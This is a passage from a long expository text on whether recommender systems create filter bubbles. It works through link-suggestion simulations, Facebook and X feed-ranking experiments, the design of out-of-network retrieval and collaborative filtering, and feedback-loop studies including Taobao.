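Most of these simulations assume that suggestions are the only source of new ties. Zhang and colleagues also let the network grow on its own, using a version of the Jackson–Rogers model. They added a phase in which everyone, not just newcomers, gets suggestions and accepts half of them. One recommender suggested random friends of friends, and another suggested people with similar hidden traits.

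Friend-of-friend suggestions lowered homophily, as Abebe and colleagues' theory predicts for unbiased closure, while similarity matching raised it. Friend-of-friend suggestions also lowered clustering, whereas clustering rose on Twitter. This is likely because this recommender picked any friend of a friend with equal probability, while Twitter's favoured those with many mutual contacts.

Both effects on homophily faded slowly after the suggestions stopped. If a suggestion connects A and B, a newcomer who befriends B can then meet A as a friend of a friend, so the suggestion leads to a second tie that no software proposed. When Zhang and colleagues removed these indirect ties from the simulation, the network returned faster to the path it would have taken without suggestions.

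Indirect ties also make real recommenders hard to evaluate. A platform would normally give suggestions to a random half of its users and compare the halves, but users in the other half also meet people through the new ties. In the simulations, such tests overestimated the effect of similarity matching on homophily and underestimated that of friend-of-friend suggestions, even after a correction for this interference. Comparing the network before and after a launch is also unreliable, because the network would have changed anyway. This matters less for Su and colleagues, who looked for a sudden jump within a few weeks.

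Averages can also hide differences between groups. When Zhang and colleagues simulated a 60% majority whose members connected mostly with the minority, friend-of-friend suggestions raised homophily in the majority and lowered it in the minority. *Link recommendations* (2022) simulated five algorithms and found that all tended to close triangles and all but one favoured accounts with many followers. The algorithms could make minorities less visible, especially when each group tended to follow the other.

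### What the simulations leave out

People in the simulations accept suggestions much more readily than real people do. In the model by Dantas Franco and colleagues, everyone accepts a suggestion and loses an old tie in every round, for up to 3,000 rounds. At one round a day, that is more than eight years. HP's employees accepted about one suggestion in nine, and they did not have to unfollow anyone to follow somebody new. Cinus and colleagues more realistically let the probability of acceptance vary with the strength of the recommendation, but for most recommenders that strength does not depend on the two people's opinions.

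These opinion models also place everyone on a single line, so two people at opposite ends have nothing in common. Real people who disagree about taxes may still agree about football. A recommender that matched them on football would increase the share of their ties that cross political groups, but a model with one opinion per person cannot represent that.

Finally, the simulations equate a tie with exposure. In Dantas Franco and colleagues' model, all of a person's friends influence their next opinion equally, and nobody else influences it. This would fit a platform that showed people every post from the accounts they follow and nothing else. But on a platform that ranks its feed, a person can follow an account for years and rarely see its posts.

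## Ranking posts from accounts a person already follows

Feed ranking can change what people see while their follow network stays the same. If two people follow the same accounts but see different mixes of posts, homophily and triadic closure can't explain the difference, because both concern who follows whom. Feed ranking is therefore a direct test of premise 5, that the recommender system pushes in the same direction as people's own choices.

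Consider again the person who follows eight accounts from their own group and two from the other, and who reads 30 of the 100 posts these accounts write each day. Suppose the software makes each post from the person's own group twice as likely to be among the 30 as each post from the other group. The cross-group share of the posts seen is then

2 / (2 + 2 × 8) = 2/18,

or about 0.11, compared with 0.20 if the posts appear in order of arrival. The person sees about three posts a day from the other group instead of six. If the software favours the other group two to one, the share is 4/12, or 0.33, and the person sees ten.

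More generally, let f be the cross-group share of the person's ties, and let w be how many times as likely an own-group post is to appear as a post from the other group. The odds that a post in the feed comes from the other group are f/(1 − f) divided by w. Homophily sets the baseline, f, but neither homophily nor triadic closure affects w. If the person scrolls through all 100 posts, w stops mattering. If the person follows nobody from the other group, the feed will contain none of that group's posts whatever the value of w.

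A ranker can favour one group without any data on groups. If a person clicks on own-group posts twice as often as on others, and the software shows posts in proportion to how likely the person is to click, w is 2. If the software learns from clicks per post shown, the ratio remains two to one and the share of other-group posts stays at 0.11. If it instead matches tomorrow's mix of posts to the mix of today's clicks, the odds halve each day, and the share falls from 0.20 to 0.11, 0.06 and 0.03. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop of this kind as a major hypothesis about how feeds polarize people, and reports that the evidence for it is mixed.

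### Which ties carry information

Most people have many more ties than they keep up with. Easley and Kleinberg describe a study in which Cameron Marlow and colleagues at Facebook sorted users' friendships by how they used them over one month. A friendship counted as reciprocal communication if messages went both ways, as one-way communication if the user sent at least one message, and as a maintained relationship if the user clicked on News Feed items about the friend or visited the friend's profile more than once. Even users with about 500 friends generally communicated with only 10 to 20 of them and passively followed fewer than 50.

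Marlow and colleagues attributed the gap between those two numbers to technologies such as News Feed. They argued that the network would look more like the small reciprocal one if people had to phone each other to keep up. The feed kept some weak ties in use, but at least 450 of the 500 still carried little or nothing. If 100 of the 500 friends belong to the other group, anywhere from none to all of the 50 who remain in view could come from that group.

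Easley and Kleinberg describe a user whose network included two tightly knit clusters of friends. Many of the links in one cluster were still in use, but few in the other were, and they suggest that the second cluster dated from an earlier period such as high school. Triadic closure had helped form both clusters, so it could not have predicted which one the user would still hear from.

These figures predate 2010 and count clicks and profile visits, so people probably saw posts from more friends than the figures suggest. They also don't distinguish posts that News Feed left out from posts that users ignored. But weak ties do matter to what people see on Facebook. *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook*, a 2015 post by three company researchers, cites earlier work showing that much of the information people see and share there comes from friends they interact with less often.

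### What friends, ranking and clicks remove

In *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, the same three researchers, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015), made the first attempt to measure how much political variety ranking takes out of a feed. They used data from July 2014 to January 2015 on the 10.1 million American users mentioned earlier, who stated their ideology on their profiles. A classifier separated links to "hard" news, such as politics and world affairs, from links to sport, entertainment and travel. The researchers kept the 226,000 hard news links that at least 20 of these users had shared and scored each by the average ideology of the people who shared it. A link that mainly conservatives share is cross-cutting for a liberal, and vice versa.

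Friends' sharing gave these users 3.8 billion opportunities to see a hard news link. The link appeared on the user's screen in only 903 million of those cases, about 24%, and users clicked in 59 million. Facebook's ranking could therefore make a large difference.

The difference it made was small. Users were less likely to see a cross-cutting link that a friend had shared than one that fitted their own views, by 8% for liberals and 5% for conservatives. In the terms of the formula above, w was about 1.09 for liberals and 1.05 for conservatives, far from the 2 in the example. Once a link was on screen, liberals were 6% less likely to click on it if it was cross-cutting, and conservatives 17% less likely. The first two rows of this table come from the study, and the last two are rough calculations from those percentages:

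| Hard news links | Cross-cutting share for liberals | Cross-cutting share for conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by random users | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by friends | 24% | 35% |
| Seen in the feed | 22.5% | 33.8% |
| Clicked | 21.5% | 29.8% |

For liberals, friends reduced the share of cross-cutting links by 21 percentage points and ranking reduced it by about 1.5. For conservatives, friends reduced it by 5 points, clicks by about 4 and ranking by about 1. These results support the first four premises of the filter bubble argument more than the fifth. They also show that, even before ranking, the ideological mix of a person's friends can differ from the mix of what those friends post. The median liberal had 20% conservative friends and the median conservative had 18% liberal friends, counting only friends who stated an ideology, but cross-cutting links made up a much larger share of what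 conservatives' friends posted than of what liberals' friends posted.

Bakshy and colleagues concluded that individual choices limit exposure to cross-cutting content more than algorithms do. For conservatives, choices about what to click reduced exposure more than ranking did, even without counting choice of friends. For liberals, ranking removed slightly more than clicking did, so the conclusion holds only if having like-minded friends counts as an individual choice. Friend lists also depend on opportunity and on Facebook's own suggestions. People click less on links further down the feed, and the researchers adjusted the click figures to remove this effect. If Facebook placed the cross-cutting links it did show lower in the feed, neither the ranking percentage nor the click percentage includes the clicks lost as a result.

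The sample was also unusual because it included only people who state an ideology on Facebook. A follow-up note, *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015), puts them at 25% of active American adults on the site. They logged in more often than others and were more likely to be men. Within the sample, people with a weaker stated ideology encountered more cross-cutting news at every stage, so other users' feeds may well have been more mixed.

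### Three altered feeds on Facebook

Five years later, Meta and outside academics changed the feeds of consenting American users for three months around the 2020 presidential election. According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, judged the studies rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. Meta could not block the publication of results.

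The experiments used a Facebook classifier that estimates each user's politics on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right). Friends scoring 0.4 or below counted as liberal and those at 0.6 or above as conservative. Pages and groups got the average score of their audiences. A source was like-minded if it fell on the user's side, cross-cutting if it fell on the other side, and neither if it fell in between.

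Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced the ranked feed with one in reverse chronological order. The same lead researchers ran another experiment, which removed reshared posts. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, kept the ranking but moved everything from like-minded sources further down for a random half of their participants. The mix of posts that people saw changed as follows:

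| Feed | Posts from like-minded sources | Posts from cross-cutting sources | Like-minded posts per cross-cutting post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default ranking | 53.7% | 20.7% | 2.6 |
| Chronological order | 48.1% | 18.7% | 2.6 |
| No reshared posts | 51.1% | 19.7% | 2.6 |
| Like-minded sources moved down | 36.2% | 27.9% | 1.3 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. The chronological feed had about 10% fewer like-minded posts, which fits premise 5, but it also had about 10% fewer cross-cutting posts. Facebook's ranking had raised both kinds of post equally, at the expense of sources in the middle. On this measure, w was almost exactly 1.

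The default feed was still far from balanced. Nyhan and colleagues found that the median American user got 50.4% of their posts from like-minded sources and 14.7% from cross-cutting ones. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their posts from like-minded sources. The chronological feed was just as lopsided, so the imbalance came mostly from people's friends, Pages and groups, and from how often those sources posted.

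Chronological order had much larger effects on what people saw and how long they spent on Facebook. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023) reports that political content rose by 15.2% from a base of 13.5% of the feed. Content from untrustworthy sources rose by 68.8% from a base of 2.6%, and uncivil content fell by 43%. Participants with the default feed spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average monthly user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, so removing the ranking cut their time by about a fifth.

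As Iyer notes, the chronological group's friends still had ranked feeds, which weakens this comparison. If ranking influenced what those friends reshared, it also influenced the chronological feed. Averages may also hide people for whom ranking tilts the feed strongly in one direction or the other.

### The two-to-one ranker in practice

The experiment by Nyhan and colleagues almost exactly reproduces the example's ranker that favours the other group. Ranking like-minded sources lower halved the number of like-minded posts per cross-cutting post, from 2.6 to 1.3, without changing anyone's friends. The average participant saw 143 posts a day from like-minded sources out of 267 with the default feed, and 92 out of 255 with the altered feed.

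Most of the replacements came from sources that were neither like-minded nor cross-cutting. Their share of posts rose by 10 percentage points, from 25.6% to 35.9%, while the share from cross-cutting sources rose by 7 points. The fixed network limited the change because the software could draw only on what people's existing sources had posted. For some people, that was little apart from like-minded posts, so the researchers chose the strongest setting that would not leave those users' feeds nearly empty.

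Participants were also more likely than the control group to engage with each like-minded post they saw, and less likely to engage with each cross-cutting one. A ranker that learned from these responses might have moved the like-minded posts back up.

### Emergency changes during the experiment

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking while the 2020 chronological-feed experiment was running. Meta intended the changes to limit the spread of voter-fraud misinformation after the election, and they made the default feed different from its usual form. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes, although they had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results.

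Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after the election. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the default feed than in the chronological one, so the emergency changes could account for a considerable part of the gap. If the full 24% reduction applied throughout the experiment, removing that reduction would still leave the default feed with about 22% less untrustworthy content. This calculation is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the emergency changes did not cover the whole period.

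Other work also suggests that these changes had an effect. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) summarizes a study by Bandy and Diakopoulos, who used browsing data from the same election and found that Facebook amplified low-quality publishers overall, but that changes to its ranking reduced visits to those publishers.

The criticism matters less for the partisan mix, which the emergency changes apparently did little to alter. The like-minded share of the default feed stayed at about 53.7% throughout the experiment, including the weeks after the election. But platforms do not announce most changes to their rankings, so a result about "the algorithm" may describe a version that no longer exists.

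### Audiences for political news

A balanced average across all posts could hide a tilt in the few about politics. For the median user in 2020, political posts made up 6.9% of what they saw and news 6.7%. González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues studied only political news in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (2023), using aggregated data on 208 million American users. For each link, they compared the people who could have seen it, those who did see it, and those who engaged with it, such as by clicking, liking or sharing.

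Their segregation index measures how much the news liberals see differs from the news conservatives see. It is the conservative share of the audience for the news a typical conservative sees, minus the same figure for a typical liberal. It is 0 if everybody sees the same news and 1 if the two sides see no news in common. If the figures were 65% and 30%, the index would be 0.35, about the level Iyer reports for the news sites people actually saw.

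Segregation rose from the potential to the actual audience, and again from the actual to the engaged audience. The first rise is the best evidence in the 2020 studies for premise 5, because it occurs between what people's sources post and what reaches their screens. But the software isn't the only influence at that step. People who visit often and scroll far see more of what their sources post, and if they are also the most partisan, segregation will rise even in an unranked feed. Aggregated data can't separate these causes, but random assignment in the chronological experiment could.

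The study also found that political news from Pages and groups was more segregated than news from friends. Ideology seems to influence people's choice of Pages and groups much more than their choice of friends. Homophily and triadic closure were originally theories about friendship, but in this study friends provided the more mixed news.

### Ranking by engagement on Twitter

A ranker can also change which posts represent each group without changing the balance between them. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then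 rated all the tweets in random order without knowing which list each came from.

Tweets in the engagement-based list were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24 standard deviations. They also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. After reading them, people felt worse about the other side and slightly better about their own. This is an imperfect test of ranking within a fixed network, because Twitter's ranked timeline could include tweets from accounts the person did not follow.

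Participants did not particularly want these political tweets. They rated the ones the software chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological list, although engagement-based ranking is known to increase time spent on Twitter. The difference between what people click on and what they say they want matters for Pariser's complaint because the software used his clicks to measure his interest in his conservative friends.

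But giving people what they ask for could narrow their feeds. The researchers' third list, built from the tweets each person most wanted to see, was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based one. Nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostile tweets aimed at the reader's own side also became rarer, while those aimed at the other side were about as common in both lists.

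Milli and colleagues had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement, so civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce. When they broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the list became much less hostile without showing more of the reader's own side. They also cite a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues that found the opposite for race and religion, with engagement ranking increasing exposure to people's own groups and ranking by stated preferences reducing it. People may be more deliberate about avoiding political opponents than about avoiding other outsiders.

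### From exposure to attitudes

Changing what people see in their feeds does not necessarily change their political attitudes. None of the three altered Facebook feeds significantly changed affective polarization (hostility towards people in the opposing party) or opinions on political issues. Removing reshares did reduce participants' knowledge of the news, and it cut the proportion of political news in their feeds by more than half. Nyhan and colleagues ruled out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on eight measures, including ideological extremity and belief in false claims.

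The researchers suggest several reasons why reducing like-minded content on Facebook did not have a larger effect. Politics is a small part of what people see on Facebook, and Facebook is a small part of where they get information. Persuasion is difficult, especially during a heated election. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not test an increase in like-minded content, which might have had a larger effect. Three months may also be too short to undo years of earlier use. PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* reports that researchers who later compared ranked and chronological feeds on X suspected that a person's first exposure to an algorithm has a lasting effect.

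Changing what kind of posts people saw had clearer effects than changing the sources. In summer 2024, Piccardi and colleagues ran a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and whose feeds were at least 5% political. A language model scored each political post on eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts with at least four of these features made up about 10.6% of what participants saw. After three days without changes, a browser extension moved these posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others.

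Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more became 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers equate these changes with about three years of the long-term trend in American polarization. Both estimates are imprecise, with confidence intervals that almost reach zero, and the survey came only a day after the experiment ended. Most participants noticed no change in their feeds, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Rates of liking and reposting did not change significantly.

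A much longer experiment found a smaller effect. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to the ordinary ranking or one of five alternatives on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 election. Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees. People given the alternatives spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X, and they reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms.

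Three of the five alternatives added or replaced posts, while the other two only reordered existing ones. One of these two moved up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity, compassion and reasoning. The other did the same but also moved down insults and moral outrage, and it was the only one of the two that reduced polarization significantly on its own.

Nyhan and colleagues estimated that they could detect changes in affective polarization as small as 0.019 standard deviations, so they would probably have detected an effect as large as 0.027. The studies differ in year, platform and method, but their results plausibly differ because they changed different things. Nyhan and colleagues halved the ratio of like-minded to cross-cutting posts, which reduced uncivil content only from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw, whereas Piccardi and colleagues removed about nine-tenths of the posts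 they targeted. How people in the feed talk about the other side may affect a person's feelings toward it more than how many of its members appear there.

Each of these experiments changed the feeds of only a tiny fraction of a platform's users, while everyone else kept writing for the existing ranking. If a platform stopped rewarding angry posts for all its users, people might write fewer of them. Stray and colleagues therefore expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarization more than their experiment did.

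## Recommending posts from accounts a person does not follow

Premise 3 of the filter bubble argument, that the feed shows what followed accounts post, is false by definition for out-of-network posts. These now make up a large part of what people see on Facebook. According to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026), they accounted for 36.6% of views in the US Feed from April to June 2026, down from 39.0% in the previous quarter. Friends' posts accounted for 20.2%, posts in groups the person had joined for 14.6%, and posts from Pages and public profiles the person followed for 14.8%. Minor features and logging discrepancies made up the other 13.8%. The figures exclude advertisements and anything people watch outside Feed. According to Meta's guide to the report, a post that fits several categories is counted as recommended if that is one of them, so any overlap inflates the recommended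 share.

Five years earlier, Meta's *Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report* (2021) had put the share of posts from family and friends at 57%. Meta has since changed its categories, so that figure isn't strictly comparable with the 20.2%, but measures of time spent also suggest a decline. PPC Land reports that a federal court, in dismissing an antitrust case against Meta, found that by 2025 friends' content took up only 17% of the time people spent on Facebook and 7% on Instagram. In a passage quoted by Tech Policy Press, the judge added that people now tend to scroll through recommended content and share it in private messages, so friends still influence what people see, but partly through messages instead of the feed.

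### Half a feed from strangers

Suppose that the person who follows eight accounts from their own group and two from the other now gets half of their feed from accounts they do not follow. That is a little more than on Facebook, where the share is about 42% if we leave out the minor features. Let r be the out-of-network fraction of the feed, g the cross-group share among the followed posts the person sees, and o the cross-group share among the out-of-network posts. The cross-group share of the whole feed is then

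(1 − r)g + ro.

In the previous section, a ranker that favoured the person's own group two to one reduced g to 0.11. With r = 0.5, the cross-group share of the feed is then about 0.26 if 40% of the out-of-network posts come from the other group, and about 0.08 if 5% do. The person follows the same ten accounts in both cases. If the software instead shows followed posts in order of arrival, g is 0.20 and the two shares are 0.30 and 0.125.

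Out-of-network posts broaden a feed when o is greater than g and narrow it when o is smaller. A platform that took 15% of its recommended posts from the other group would broaden the ranked feed and narrow the unranked one. As r approaches 1, the effect of a person's follows on the mix of posts they see shrinks to zero. Someone who follows nobody from the other group could then get half of their feed from that group, and someone with perfectly mixed follows could get none.

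### How platforms find and rank these posts

When a platform ranks posts from accounts a person follows, the person's choice of accounts has already limited the pool to a few hundred or a few thousand posts. For posts from other accounts, the pool is nearly everything public on the platform, so the software first has to cut it down to a manageable number of candidates, a step engineers call retrieval.

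X publishes the code for its For You feed. The description that X (2026) attached to the May 2026 version sets out roughly these steps:

1. The software collects the person's recent actions, such as likes, replies and reposts, together with other data, including the list of accounts they follow.
2. One component gathers recent posts from those accounts. Another searches posts from the whole platform and retrieves the ones that best match the person.
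3. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the person has already seen, and posts from accounts they have blocked or muted.
4. A model predicts how likely the person is to respond to each remaining post in each of 15 ways, from liking it to reporting it.
5. The software combines these predictions into one score, lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, adjusts the scores of out-of-network posts, and shows the posts with the highest results.

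The matching in step 2 relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a person or a post. One neural network turns the person's history into an embedding, and another does the same for each post. The software multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the products to get a score. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, one for politics (negative for left, positive for right) and one for football. A left-leaning football fan might have the embedding (−0.5, 2). A right-leaning author's post about last night's match, with the embedding (0.5, 1.5), would score −0.25 + 3 = 2.75. A left-wing post about taxes, with the embedding (−1, 0), would score 0.5. The software would retrieve the football post first, despite the author's opposing politics, because the two people share an interest in football.

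Real embeddings are much longer. Even the small model that X released uses embeddings of 256 numbers. Training sets these values, so a single number need not correspond to a subject a person would recognise.

Step 5 can favour or disfavour posts from the other group, depending on how much each response counts. Suppose that a like has a weight of 1, a reply 5 and a block −20 (these weights are invented for illustration). A post the person agrees with has a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a block, so it scores 0.10 + 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.13. An opponent's post has a 4% chance of a like, a 4% chance of a reply, which may be angry, and the same chance of a block, so it scores 0.22 and ranks higher. If its chance of a block is 0.6% instead, its score falls to 0.12 and it ranks lower.

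TikTok's For You feed works in much the same way, according to a 2024 explanation from TikTok. The system retrieves a large number of videos that have passed moderation, predicts how likely the person is to like, share, finish or skip each one, and sorts them by a combined score. It then replaces some consecutive videos that are too similar, such as those that use the same sound. Rules at various stages also require, for example, that some videos come from creators in the person's region. The accounts a person follows are one of many signals, along with language, region and viewing history.

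Google engineers described a similar division for YouTube in 2016. One neural network reduced millions of videos to a few hundred candidates, and a second ranked those candidates by how long the person would probably watch. Meta uses a system called SilverTorch for retrieval in the feeds and videos of several of its apps. In the usual design for such systems, a model computes an embedding of each user's interests (Meta, 2026).

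All these systems include some check for variety. X limits repeated authors, TikTok limits repeated sounds, and Facebook avoids showing several posts in a row from the same group or Page, according to Meta. But a feed could pass each of these checks and still contain only one side of a debate. X's model also scores each post without reference to the other candidates, so a post in favour of a policy gets the same predictions whether it is the first such post or the tenth.

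Published code alone doesn't show how a feed behaves. In its commentary *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI doubted that releasing part of the code would make clear how the feed works, partly because the role of X's Grok model in setting priorities was uncertain. The small model that X added in May lets outsiders run the whole process, but how the full-sized model treats political posts depends on what it has learned from X's users.

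### People and posts as one network

People do not choose the accounts behind out-of-network posts, so the best way to apply network-formation models to these posts is to redraw the network. People and posts both become nodes, and an edge forms whenever a person engages with a post. This is the social-affiliation network from the section on triadic closure, with posts as the foci and no friendships. A recommendation is then a proposed new edge, just as an account suggestion is in the follow network.

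Many recommenders propose these edges by collaborative filtering, which recommends to a person what others with similar past behaviour engaged with. In an example from TikTok, if another user has engaged with two of the same videos as you, the system may predict that you will engage with a third video that this user liked.

Suppose a platform has three users:

- Omar has watched a video about sourdough and one about bicycle repair.
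- Priya has watched the same two videos and one about rent control.
- Tom has watched the bicycle video, one about football and one about chess.

The software can measure how alike two users are by using Jaccard's coefficient on the videos they have watched. Omar and Priya have both watched two of the three videos that either has watched, which gives 0.67, while Omar and Tom have only one of four in common, which gives 0.25. The software scores each video Omar has not seen by adding up his similarity to everyone who has watched it. The video about rent control scores 0.67, and the ones about football and chess score 0.25 each, so the software shows Omar the one about rent control.

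In network terms, this combines two kinds of closure. Focal closure would connect Omar and Priya because they share an interest, and membership closure would then lead Omar to take up another of Priya's interests. Collaborative filtering produces the same result without a tie forming between them, and neither needs to know the other exists.

The count of shared videos also plays the same role as the count of mutual friends in an account recommender. Two three-step paths lead from Omar to the rent-control video, one through sourdough and one through bicycles, and only one leads to football. But no triangles can form, because every edge joins a person to a post. When Omar watches the rent-control video, the new edge completes a loop of four nodes (Omar, sourdough, Priya, rent control). The clustering coefficient, the usual measure of triadic closure, would therefore stay at zero however many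 of these loops formed.

We can use the redrawn network to estimate a cross-group share. Suppose there are two equal groups, each post belongs to its author's group, and 20% of everybody's engagement is with posts from the other group. By symmetry, 20% of each post's audience then comes from the other group too. The simplest collaborative filter takes three random steps, from a person to a post, to another person who engaged with it, and to another of that person's posts. The last post belongs to the other group if exactly one of the steps crosses between groups, or if all three do. With f = 0.2, the probability is

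3f(1 − f)² + f³ = 0.384 + 0.008,

or about 0.39. That is almost the same as the 40% in the broader of the two example feeds. It is also higher than the 0.32 for a friend of a friend, because a third step gives the path another chance to cross. As with triadic closure, a filter with no bias towards either group mixes the groups more than people's own choices do.

This figure falls to 0.20 if the software consults only the people most similar to the user and all of them belong to the user's own group, because only the last step can then cross between groups. Ranking can reduce the original figure further. The share drops below 0.20 if own-group candidates are more than about 2.6 times as likely as the others to survive ranking, and reaches 0.05, the figure for the narrower example feed, if they are about 12 times as likely. When Facebook ranked news links from friends in 2014 and 2015, the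 comparable ratio was less than 1.1. Ranking friends' posts is a different task, because the person has already chosen those friends, but a ratio of 12 would be a very large bias.

### Where the analogy breaks down

The first difficulty is that Omar and Priya are strangers. Easley and Kleinberg explain triadic closure by opportunity, trust and incentive, and only opportunity has a counterpart here. Omar has no added reason to trust the video because he doesn't see Priya's name beside it, so the 35% increase that Mosleh and colleagues measured when people could see a mutual connection doesn't apply. There is also no incentive, since nobody is under strain from Omar and Priya not having met.

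The connections also do not last. A follow can last for years, but Omar's similarity score with Priya changes whenever either of them watches something. X also removes posts that a person has already seen, so it uses each recommended edge only once. A collaborative filter could therefore narrow a feed, and broaden it again, faster than triadic closure could do the same to a network.

A third problem is that the software chooses among the candidates to maximize predicted engagement. In the network models, a person meets a friend of a friend by chance and then accepts or refuses. On X or TikTok, the ranker does most of the refusing in advance by leaving out posts it predicts the person would ignore. This can produce homophily if people respond more to their own group, or the opposite if they reply to people who annoy them. Counting shared neighbours won't show which effect is stronger.

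New systems rely less on neighbours. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), the company's finance chief, Susan Li, said that over half of the recommended content in Instagram's Feed was less than a day old, more than double the proportion a year earlier. Few people will have engaged with a post that new. But a language model now analyses features such as topic and tone in every public Reel and Feed post on Instagram, so the software can match a post to a person before the post has built up an audience. This matching is closer to homophily than to triadic closure, except that the similarity is between a person and a post.

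Mark Zuckerberg said on the same call that AI-generated material would become a third source of content, alongside posts from friends and posts from unfollowed creators. A video that software makes for one viewer may have no author to assign to either group. The cross-group share would then be undefined for that video, although the video could still present one side of an argument.

### Recommendation, click, retraining

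Retraining is the step that can narrow an out-of-network feed over time. The software learns what to recommend next from people's clicks on the posts it has already recommended. In the three-user example, once Omar has watched the rent-control video, his similarity to Priya rises from 0.67 to 1, and his similarity to Tom falls from 0.25 to 0.20. The football video becomes a weaker candidate for Omar's feed, even though he has never seen it and has done nothing to suggest he dislikes football.

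A lack of data can have the same effect. Suppose a person would click on 10% of their own group's posts and 8% of the other group's. If the software shows them ten posts from the other group, there is about a 43% chance that they click on none of them (0.92^10). If the software then stops showing such posts, it will never collect the evidence that would correct the mistake. To avoid this, a recommender has to keep showing some posts with low predicted scores, a practice known as exploration.

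Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this loop in communities of 100 users, with ten new items appearing at every step. Each user had fixed tastes, knew on average 98% of an item's value to them, and chose one item at a time. The simulation multiplied the value a user expected from an item by the item's rank in the list raised to the power −0.8, so a user would choose the tenth item over the first only if they expected it to be about 6.3 times as valuable.

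Chaney and colleagues compared six recommenders. Four were realistic and based their suggestions on overall popularity, item content, patterns in everyone's past choices, or the choices of a user's social contacts. The other two were benchmarks, one that recommended at random and one that had access to users' true tastes. In one version of the simulation, the software trained once, halfway through. In the other, it trained at every step after the tenth on all the data so far, including choices that its earlier recommendations had influenced.

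The loop made users' choices more alike, although their tastes never changed, and more cycles increased the effect. Users gained nothing in return, and those whose choices served them worst had become the most like other people. *T-RECS* (2021), a paper on a simulation tool that implements the same set-up, states that users became more homogeneous than they would have been with recommendations that matched their real preferences.

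In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, users became more similar both to everybody else and to their nearest neighbours, whereas Pariser feared that people would end up in separate universes. The two kinds of convergence have opposite implications for the cross-group share. If the whole platform converges on the same popular posts, each person's feed approaches the mix of those posts, and groups see more of the same things. If people converge on their nearest neighbours, and those neighbours mostly belong to their own group, the groups drift apart. The simulation had no groups like those in the running example, so it can't show which effect would be larger.

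Chaney and colleagues assumed that recommendations do not change people's tastes, which they thought reasonable over short periods. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, a 2019 paper by Ray Jiang, Silvia Chiappa and colleagues, drops that assumption. In their model, seeing an item can change a person's interest in it, which then affects the clicks the software learns from. They treat the reinforcement of interests as the echo chamber and the narrowing of what the software offers as the filter bubble. This is a theoretical result from a simplified model, and data are needed to determine how strongly exposure changes real interests.

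### A shop without a social network

One way to test the loop is to study a platform where people have no friends or follows. Ge, Zhao and colleagues (2020) studied Taobao, Alibaba's online shopping platform, in *Understanding Echo Chambers in E-commerce Recommender Systems*. They observed that shoppers still affect each other indirectly, because recommendations draw on the behaviour of similar users. If feeds on Taobao narrow, neither homophily in friendships nor triadic closure can be the cause.

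Ge and colleagues collected the records of 86,192 users from January to May 2019 and discarded the first two months to give users time to get used to the platform and the software time to adapt to them. They then picked out 6,183 "followers", who had clicked on at least one item in 80% or more of the recommendation pages they saw, and 6,979 "ignorers", who had done so in 20% or fewer. They measured diversity as the average distance between the embeddings of the items recommended to each person, at the start and end of the period.

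| | Diversity at the start | Diversity at the end |
|---|---|---|
| People who followed recommendations | 1.0945 | 1.0882 |
| People who ignored them | 1.0992 | 1.0989 |

Diversity fell for the followers and did not change significantly for the ignorers. The feedback loop predicts this, since the software learns most about the people who click on its suggestions. Ge and colleagues also sorted users into clusters by the items they clicked on, and the followers' clusters changed less over the three months than the ignorers' did. The evidence from purchases was weaker. One of the two cluster measures showed steadier tastes among the followers, and the other showed no difference, perhaps because income and prices limit what people buy more than what they look at.

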